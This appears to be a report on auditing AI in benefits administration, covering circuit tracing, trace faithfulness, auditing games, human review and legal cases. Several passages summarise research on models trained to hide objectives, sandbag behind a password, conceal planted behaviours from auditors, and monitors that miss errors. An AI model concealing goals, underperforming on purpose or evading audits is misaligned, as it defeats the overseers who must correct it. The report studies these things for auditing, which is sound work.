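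The benefits auditor could run the same experiment on 200 traces in which the model settles on high rent as the reason. Suppose that setting the direction for "high rent for this income" to its average removes rent from 90 of the traces, and that none of 99 random directions removes it from more than 25. If the rent direction were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1% chance of ranking first among all 100, so the auditor can report that the model's representation of housing costs influenced the reason it chose.

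### Tracing a circuit

An auditor can use an intervention to test one suspected step, but has to know which step to suspect. *Circuit Tracing* introduces a method of the same name to search for the steps themselves.

1. Researchers train a more readable substitute for part of the model. It is built from *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million of them.
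2. They run a prompt and record which features are active, adding a correction for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
3. They compute how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others on the way to one output token, and discard the weak connections.
4. They label the remaining features and group similar ones, which gives a diagram of the steps.
5. They intervene in the original model to check whether it behaves as the diagram predicts.

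In the best-known result, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. The diagram showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it had to end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

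Both the answer and the described method are correct, so checking the sum or the logic of the explanation would not have revealed the mismatch. The mismatch does not imply an intention to deceive. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations. A model's explanation in a letter about benefits could differ from its actual reasoning in the same way, since the model has presumably read many letters in which officials gave sensible reasons.

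The researchers also tested whether the final-digit features did what their labels implied. These features were active when the model predicted the year 1995 in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959. When the researchers replaced the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features with the "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the labels were right.

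A circuit found in one model may not exist in another. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and found that the models represent numbers on a helix and appear to add by manipulating it.

Circuit tracing also fails often. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes. The substitute model leaves out how the original selects which earlier words to use, so the diagram is a hypothesis about the real model. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

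The benefits office's prompts are much longer, and each diagram explains only one token of a letter. An auditor could trace only the word "rent" in the sentence that gives the reason. Even then, at three hours per letter, tracing all 4,000 would take one person about seven years, and most of the diagrams might be unusable. The method therefore suits a few disputed letters, and some of those attempts will probably fail.

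### Four properties that need separate evidence

Li and colleagues distinguish four properties and argue that people who use reasoning traces to oversee AI often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

| Property | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | An observer can read some form of the reasoning | Access to a trace or summary |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The trace reflects the computation that produced the output | Probes together with interventions |
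| Behavioural monitorability | A particular monitor can detect a particular fault | Better accuracy than a simple baseline on new cases |
| Mechanistic localizability | Changing a small part of the model changes the behaviour predictably | Interventions on that part |

In a study of security flaws, a monitor did badly even though it had all the information it could reasonably need. The monitor, a jury of three OpenAI models, received the code, the DeepSeek model's trace and answer, and the correct answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its ratings matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while rating every analysis correct would have matched 53%. The jury also fell below this baseline on two larger models' analyses. Across all three models, it rated only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

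In one of its mistakes, the jury accepted the DeepSeek model's argument that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for copying it. This flaw could not exist, because the functions that measure and copy text all stop at the first null character. A human expert with the same materials rejected the argument.

Such a jury would probably do better than 42% in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately included more monitoring errors than a random sample would contain. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury was right 66% of the time, and a jury with models from three companies reached 71%. Newer models may do better. Even so, an auditor who wants an AI jury to check the office's 4,000 letters should first have experts grade a sample, then test whether the jury is more accurate on it than always giving the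 most common grade would be.

In another experiment, the monitor's success did not show whether the trace was useful. Li and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, much as in the hint tests on self-explanations, by saying that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. The monitor, GPT-5.4, was given the trace, the final answer and the answer key, and correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because all the changed answers were wrong and all the unchanged ones were correct.

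The researchers then tried to locate the part of the model where the hint took effect, using *activation patching*. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it and measured how far the model's preference returned to normal. If *m* is the model's preference for the correct answer over the hinted one, the restored share is

*R* = (*m* patched − *m* hinted) / (*m* clean − *m* hinted).

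If the preference is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, *R* is 3/6, or one half.

None of seven tests identified a small part of the model that controlled the hint's effect. A search of 144 places (six layers by 24 token positions) found some that looked promising, but they failed in follow-up tests. In a search that large, a few places are likely to look promising by chance, so an auditor should always confirm such a finding on cases not used in the search. These results do not prove that the traces were unfaithful, because the hint's effect may be spread across the model or the methods may be too crude to find it.

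### Audits with a known answer

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a real system can't be certain that it has no faults. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model, a second AI system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without these samples failed. A public auditor should therefore ask a supplier for the training data as well as the model's weights.

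Auditors did much worse in a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. At the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, one team prepared five models. Two performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had harmless quirks meant to attract suspicion. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours using transcripts, varied prompts and probes for deception, but classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that hid their abilities and accusing all three honest ones.

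The probes correctly signalled deception in one model. They also produced false alarms, partly because the other team had trained some models to use double negatives. The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. Training on one correct answer restored full performance in every model that had been hiding its abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well. An agency could therefore use such training to restore a model's performance without being able to prove that its supplier had made the model hide its abilities.

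One team auditing a few models is too small a sample to give a reliable success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the auditing game many times. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of its final ten guesses was right.

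The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only a chat interface and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings and had the target model continue them as plain text, outside the chat format. Adding white-box tools, which do use the internals, had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers had trained the target models.

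| How the models learned the behaviour | How they learned to conceal it | Average effect of white-box tools | Effect of the best black-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | By imitating discreet answers | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Success reached 86.6% |
| From documents describing it | Also from examples of confessions to avoid | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | Success reached 82.6% |
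| From example conversations | By imitating discreet answers | Almost none | A modest gain |
| From example conversations | Also from examples of confessions to avoid | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | Almost none |

A tool can make an investigation worse by drawing attention to the wrong things. One white-box tool, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they did not have. Other tools found useful evidence that the agent failed to interpret. In models trained to fake solutions to impossible programming tasks, one tool identified features about programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about coding.

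Internal access sometimes helped a great deal. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, in 8 with a tool that lists active features and in 14 with one that describes activations in words. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

These results weaken the argument that auditors need white-box access to find hidden behaviour, but they don't settle the question. The agent was a small model, and a more capable one might use the internal evidence better. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that develop by accident. Some of the best black-box tools require the auditor to bypass the chat format or write the start of the model's reply, which a hosted service may not allow. A contract that promises an auditor "black-box access" should specify these options.

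### How ready the methods are

According to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, developers have started to use simple probes in some live systems, but more advanced white-box methods are still experimental and not mature enough for broad safety-critical uses. The institute thinks today's oversight methods largely work well for current systems, but it expects them to weaken as AI changes and thinks the newer methods could not yet make up for the loss.

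The report appeared in May 2026, before a series of encouraging findings about neurons, the small units that do much of a model's computation. Researchers had long thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so they trained substitute models with separate features. If people can interpret neurons directly, an auditor can study the model itself without worrying about errors in the substitute.

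In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave early evidence that neurons are readable, finding that they describe a model's activity as sparsely as learned features do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which looks confusing until one sees that it adds the name "John" in both cases.

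A model can be hard to read even if each of its neurons has a clear meaning. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked this claim in 23 models by counting how many neurons each needed per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An auditor can read Allegheny County's 126 weights in an afternoon, but nobody can read the neurons behind one word of a letter in that time. The auditor would need software to summarise them and would then have to check the summary.

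Neurons are already useful for narrower tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared adapted models with the originals and found that differences between the two versions' neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. This method would suit an agency whose supplier has adapted a publicly available model, because the auditor can download the original. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. An agency should be wary of a supplier's assurance that it has removed knowledge from a model.

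The leading research teams have turned to more limited goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on monitoring activations for problems that models do not put into words and on investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigating one incident in depth is close to what a public auditor does with a disputed decision, so methods from this work may become useful to auditors sooner than a full account of how a model works.

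### Recording which links were tested

Until then, an auditor will usually have good evidence for some steps of an argument and none for others. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a reasoning trace attach a *licensing statement*. It names the property claimed and the material examined, then lists each link the claim depends on as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed. The conclusion is licensed if every link is supported, and not licensed if any link is unsupported. If no link is unsupported but at least one is assumed, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the auditor should say how to test the assumption.

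For the applicant who pays €1,150 in rent, a statement for the benefits office could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | The letter faithfully explains why the risk model selected this application |
| Scope | This applicant, with risk model version 7, and a sample of 200 traces from the language model |
| Material examined | The 30 inputs, the score, the full prompt, the model's activations, the raw trace and the letter |
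| From the rent to the score | **Supported.** With a rent of €1,050, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.79, below the cut-off of 0.80 |
| From the score to the language model | **Unsupported.** The prompt includes the rent and income from the application form, but neither the score nor any information about which features raised it |
| From the language model's computation to the trace | **Supported.** Neutralising the direction for housing costs removed rent from 90 of the 200 traces, including this applicant's, against at most 25 for any of 99 random directions |
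| From the trace to the letter | **Assumed.** Changing the reason in the trace and generating the letter again would test this |
| From the letter to the official's approval | **Assumed.** Planting wrong reasons in some draft letters would show whether the official notices them |
| Licensed | A rent €100 lower would have kept this application out of investigation |
| Conditionally licensed | The letter cites rent because the language model treated the rent as high for the income |
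| Not licensed | The letter reports why the risk model selected this application |

In this example, the rent affected the score and the letter cited the rent, so a quick check would find the letter true. But the statement shows that the rent's effect on the score was not why the letter cited it, so other letters from the same process may be wrong. The office could fix this by rerunning the risk model with a lower rent before drafting the letter and including the result in the prompt.

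One weakness of the format is that it sets no minimum standard for calling a link supported. Li and colleagues count the link to the monitor in their example as supported because GPT-5.4 was right in all 22 cases, even though the rule that ignored the trace did equally well. An auditor should therefore put the result and the baseline beside each verdict, as the table does for the random directions, so readers can see how much support the link has.

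## Checking what human reviewers add

In the last step of the benefits office's process, an official reads each draft letter and signs it. The office may present that signature as its safeguard against every earlier mistake. An auditor can test this by checking how often officials overrule the model, how long they spend on each case, and whether they notice errors the auditor has planted. The auditor also has to check whether the officials had the information they needed to notice those errors.

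### What an override rate shows

Suppose the office starts letting the official cancel a flag before the letter goes out. In the first year, the risk model flags 4,000 applications and the official cancels 40 of the flags, an override rate of 1%.

To interpret that figure, the auditor needs to know how many flags were wrong. The auditor could count a flag as wrong if experienced caseworkers, with the whole file and plenty of time, agree that nothing in it justified an investigation. A flag is not wrong just because the investigation found nothing, since there may have been good grounds for looking. Suppose the caseworkers re-read 400 flagged files drawn at random, without knowing which flags the official cancelled, and judge 60 of the flags, or 15%, to be wrong.

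Even if all the official's cancellations were right, they removed only 1 wrong flag for every 100 raised. At least 14 in every 100 flags were therefore wrong and not cancelled, which affects about 560 people a year. In general, the share of flags that are wrong and not cancelled is at least *w* − *o*, where *w* is the share of flags that are wrong and *o* is the override rate. With a sample of 400, *w* probably lies between 12% and 19%, so the auditor can be confident that this minimum is about 11 in every 100.

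Some cancellations may also be mistakes. Suppose the caseworkers read all 40 cancelled files and conclude that 10 of those flags were right.

| | Flag was wrong | Flag was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cancelled it | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Official signed the letter | 570 | 3,390 | 3,960 |
| Total | 600 | 3,400 | 4,000 |

The official caught 30 of about 600 wrong flags, or 5%. Only 15% of all flags were wrong, but three quarters of the cancelled flags were, so the cancellations were far from random. The official seems able to recognise a wrong flag but rarely does so.

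The override rate alone could have misled the auditor in either direction. If only 1% of flags had been wrong, an official who cancelled 1% could have made no mistakes. An official who cancelled 600 flags at random would look vigilant, but would cancel only about 90 wrong flags and about 510 correct ones.

AUSPUBLAW (2025), an Australian public-law blog, cites the law professor Adam Samaha's view that rubber-stamping can produce good decisions with a tolerable use of resources when officials have too much work. That may be true of an office whose recommendations are reliable. But the office then has to prove their reliability some other way, because a signature given without checking is no evidence of it.

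### Time, missing information and planted errors

The office's software can record when the official opens a file, which documents they look at, and when they sign. Suppose the median time from opening to signing is 40 seconds and a file takes at least four minutes to read. At that pace the official spends about 44 hours a year on the 4,000 cases, but reading them all would take at least 267 hours. A short time is strong evidence that the official did not read the file, but a long time is only weak evidence that they did, because they may have left the file open during lunch.

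More time would help only with errors that the official can see. The auditor should list the likely errors and check whether the official's screen shows the information needed to detect each one.

| Error | What would reveal it | Does the official see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The letter misstates the applicant's rent | The application form | Yes |
| A relative pays part of the rent | The applicant's covering note | Only by opening the attachment |
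| The software passed on a weekly rent as a monthly one | The 30 numbers the risk model received | No |
| The letter blames the rent, but the rent made no difference | A rerun of the risk model with a lower rent | No |

The auditor can then plant errors to measure how many the official catches. Airports similarly test security staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. Suppose the auditor slips 100 altered drafts into the ordinary queue over several months. Fifty misstate the rent given on the form, and fifty give a reason that a rerun has shown to be false. The official catches 12 of the drafts with the wrong rent and none of those with a false reason.

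Officials caught 24% of the visible errors, and the true rate probably lies between 14% and 37%. For invisible errors, the true rate could be as high as 6%. More time or training might help officials catch more visible errors, but even diligent officials would not catch many more invisible ones unless the office put the result of the rerun on their screens.

The auditor must stop letters altered to test reviewers from reaching applicants, and should use few of them, because an official who keeps finding errors will start to read more carefully than usual. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. There is a strong case for such tests, because an agency that has never tested its reviewers cannot know whether they catch errors.

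### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

The office could also show the official an explanation of each flag. Recent experiments suggest that explanations often make people more likely to agree with a model but no better at spotting its mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice with or without a written rationale. The rationale raised the share who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. There was no sign that the rationale affected agreement differently when the advice was right and when it was wrong, so the improvement is not evidence that people had learned to tell the two apart.

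An agency could report such a result as a success. If 85% of the advice is right, these rates imply that overall accuracy rises from about 65% to 69%, even though reviewers catch no more errors than before. Accuracy rises because people accept more of the advice and most of it is right. An auditor who wants to know whether review works as a safeguard should ask for separate results for cases where the advice was wrong.

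Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. The participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered a question themselves, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but the explanation significantly raised their confidence. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they were also rejecting many correct answers. The more confident they were at the start, the less likely they were to adopt an AI answer that contradicted their own.

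The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI trusted wrong AI suggestions 73.3% of the time when these came with a text explanation, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group most often, at 59.0%. These comparisons use small subsets of the data, so the exact figures may not hold up elsewhere, but they are a good reason to test an office's own officials with the format they actually use.

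*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that used explanations identifying the relevant passages of evidence and how they supported the AI's verdict or its level of certainty. People who saw these explanations did not follow wrong advice more often than people who saw none. The researchers suggest that pointing to the evidence may make inconsistencies easier to notice, but they warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive.

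That result shows an absence of harm rather than a benefit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found no significant difference in over-reliance between the groups (*p* = 0.307), even though participants rated the explanations as helpful. So if an agency surveys its officials and finds that they like the explanations, it has learned very little about whether the officials catch more errors.

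Reviewers do better when they have information of their own. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the technical fault that gave some of Allegheny County's call screeners wrong risk scores. They found that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The screeners had spoken to the person who reported the family and could search the county's records, while the benefits official has only a form and a letter written from that form.

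### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminated openly. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

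The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One had no AI, another had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The software used LIME to show how much each characteristic had counted. In one example, the screen showed two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". The researchers also told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

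Professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one, which also tilted choices against Italians. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

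Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have seen frequent disagreement and missed that the model had still reversed the direction of the gender gap.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment can prove. Everyone who had an AI also had the explanations, so it cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without them. Participants also had a financial reason to accept the discriminatory grades, because following either model would have earned most of them more money. But officials with targets to meet face similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews participants tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

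Overrides can also introduce bias. The professionals' preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the decisions to override. In the benefits office, 60% of flagged applicants were born in the country, so an even-handed official who cancelled 40 flags would have cancelled about 24 for these applicants. If the official cancelled 32 for them instead, a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than two audits in a hundred. The auditor would then have to check whether flags on applicants born in the country were wrong more often, or whether the official gave those applicants the benefit of the doubt more readily.

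### The duty to make inquiries

English law already requires public officials to inform themselves before they decide. The duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to abolish its selective grammar schools, but after an election the new council decided to keep them, so it had to choose pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to abolish the grammar schools as previously agreed.

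The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the Secretary of State. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that the same duty applies when an official acts on an AI recommendation. The safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so for those decisions the question is whether the official had a sufficient basis for relying on the system. Huq thinks reasonable inquiry has to cover the system's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case, when AI materially influences a decision. How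 much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

The duty to inquire is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into. Even if further inquiry would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq replies that the standard can stay as it is, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

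Huq's argument would apply well to the benefits office if the office were in England. An official who signs 99% of what the model flags relies on it almost completely, and an office that had never measured how many flags were wrong would struggle to show that it had informed itself. The office could reasonably reply that an investigation is itself an inquiry, made before anyone loses money. The duty would therefore require more of the office when it refuses benefits than when it decides to investigate.

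An auditor can therefore ask for documents showing which tests of the model the office had, who read them, and whether they did so before relying on the model. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) similarly criticises the lack of an adequate assessment of how two tools used in British asylum cases affect the quality of decisions. It also criticises the weak safeguards against inaccurate information becoming part of a decision.

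### South Africa's relief grants

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. The social security agency automatically checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. If deposits in a month exceeded R624, the system treated the applicant as having too much income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money received for someone else.

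In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down the rules behind these checks. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) noted that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable, because the government did not update them regularly. The judge called it "incomprehensible" that the agency went on using them. The agency's own reports had described the bank check as a blunt instrument. Twala concluded that the government kept these checks to reduce the number of people it had to pay.

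People could appeal to a tribunal, but the regulations barred them from submitting any evidence they had not included in the original application. Someone whose cousin had paid R700 into their account for safekeeping could not then submit a letter from the cousin. The government conceded in court that this was too narrow.

At the next stage of the case, the organisations that had sued argued that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). A tribunal that sees only the information behind the original decision will tend to repeat the original mistake, so an auditor who saw only the appeal figure could wrongly conclude that the first decisions were nearly always right.

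Anyone could understand a rule that compares deposits with R624, and the agency knew what was wrong with it, so opacity did not cause this harm. The size of the harm is less certain. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government had also lowered the income limit and made applications online-only, so it is unclear how much of the drop the automated checks caused.

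The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November, and the government was holding back its policy for a permanent replacement until the court ruled (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

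### Averaged income in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the MiDAS system in October 2013 to detect fraud. When a claimant's reported earnings did not match the employer's records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If it received no satisfactory answer, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment.

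The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. The system had made 40,195 of them without staff, and 85% were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff may have prevented many errors, though they may also have received different kinds of cases. Either way, their involvement was not an adequate safeguard, because 44% of the findings were still wrong.

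Some of the harm in Michigan came from opacity. Claimants who sued said the notices did not explain why the agency suspected them, so they could not rebut the accusation. They also said the system spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, which made someone who had worked for only part of it appear to have hidden income. But officials did not need to understand the software to see the basic fault, because fraud requires intent and a mismatch between two records does not show it.

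Australia made the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme called Robodebt, the government took people's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have under-reported income 13 times and to owe a debt. The scheme largely removed the staff who used to check such discrepancies and left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

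In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The calculation was simple, so the failure can't be blamed on an unreadable model. Lawyers in the responsible department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income might not be lawful. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled repeatedly that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, so they stayed unpublished, and it kept issuing debts calculated the same way for more than two years. An auditor with access to the department's legal advice and the tribunal rulings against it could have found the fault without testing the software.

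## Deciding whether good results can stand in for verified reasons

An audit may give the benefits office solid figures on how often its model is wrong but little evidence of why the model selects the people it does. The city then has to decide whether the figures are enough. Philosophers have debated this question mostly in the context of medicine, where the case for relying on results is strongest, and their arguments only partly apply to government offices.

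### Lithium, pneumonia and livers

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly why it steadies a patient's mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this example to argue that accuracy should matter more than explainability in medical AI. As *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) summarises the argument, doctors often rely on a treatment because tests have shown that it works, even though they cannot say why, so it would be inconsistent to demand more of an AI system. Demanding explanations may also harm patients if developers sacrifice accuracy to provide them.

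Plausible reasons can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this theory was false. The surgeons could explain exactly what they were doing, but their patients would have been better off if treatment had been based on measured results.

London's argument depends on someone having measured the right thing. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated people with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. London argues that users should restrict such a system to the exact task it was tested on. This is right, but someone has to notice that the tasks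 differ. The researchers noticed because a readable model trained on the same data had learned the same odd rule.

Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters most when the aim is to get the most benefit from limited resources. They object to extending London's view to decisions about who receives a scarce resource, such as a donated liver. A diagnosis concerns one patient, but giving a liver to one patient denies it to another, who can reasonably ask why. They argue that fair procedure therefore requires explainability, so that people can hold someone accountable and detect bias. The same concern applies to a benefits office, because high overall accuracy does not explain why the office refused a particular person's claim.

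Another argument for interpretable systems appeals only to results. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and argues that this gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. Even an accurate system does no good if staff ignore it. This may matter little in a benefits office where the official already signs 99% of what the opaque model flags.

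### Asking more of machines than of people

A bank official who takes a liking to a well-dressed applicant may approve the loan, cite the applicant's income as the reason, and believe that explanation. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent people are, and so hold machines to an unrealistically high standard.

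Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires and explaining it by the mechanism in their brains. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, we say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. We could in principle describe what happened in her brain, but nobody who asked why she stayed in would want that. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should also be given in terms of beliefs and desires. They support a right to explanation and object only to the form some people want it to take. Their main target is a 2018 House of Lords committee report, which would delay the use of neural networks in decisions that substantially affect people's lives until there is a "full and satisfactory explanation" of what they decide. The committee would accept less accurate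 systems to get this, although no human official could meet its standard.

Scott Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that an AI system may be as transparent as a person and still not be transparent enough. His reason is that the hidden part of human judgement is stable and similar across people, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. Hill's most extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, but his more ordinary worry applies to a benefits office. A manager there knows roughly how officials go wrong and can watch for prejudice against foreign names or carelessness late on a Friday, whereas a new model may disadvantage people in a way that nobody has thought to look for.

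Zerilli and colleagues can reply that human prejudice often survives contrary evidence, whereas a developer can correct a model's data. Caputo makes the related point that correcting a model corrects every case it handles, while overturning one biased official's decision does little for the next applicant. This scale is a disadvantage until someone finds the fault, because the model repeats its mistake in every case. An office with 20 officials has 20 sets of prejudices, which partly cancel out, but an office with one model has only one set, which makes an expensive search for faults worthwhile.

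There are two further reasons to require more evidence about a machine's decisions than about an official's. First, an explanation at Mary's level cannot reveal an engineering fault. If the software has passed on a weekly rent as a monthly one, "the rent looks wrong for this income" may accurately explain the high score without telling the applicant what went wrong. Second, an auditor can rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official. It seems reasonable to require this evidence for machines, since we would also require it from people if they could provide it.

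### What an explanation is for

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) rejects the idea that developers must choose between accuracy and reasons. She argues that they should build readable models from the start, because attempts to explain unreadable ones are likely to perpetuate bad practice. The Allegheny figures support this view, since the county's readable formula ranked cases about as well as two unreadable models did. The benefits office's data are also a table of 30 features, so before the city weighs accuracy against readability, it should ask the supplier to train a readable model on the same applications, which may prove just as accurate. Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to a language model that reads medical reports.

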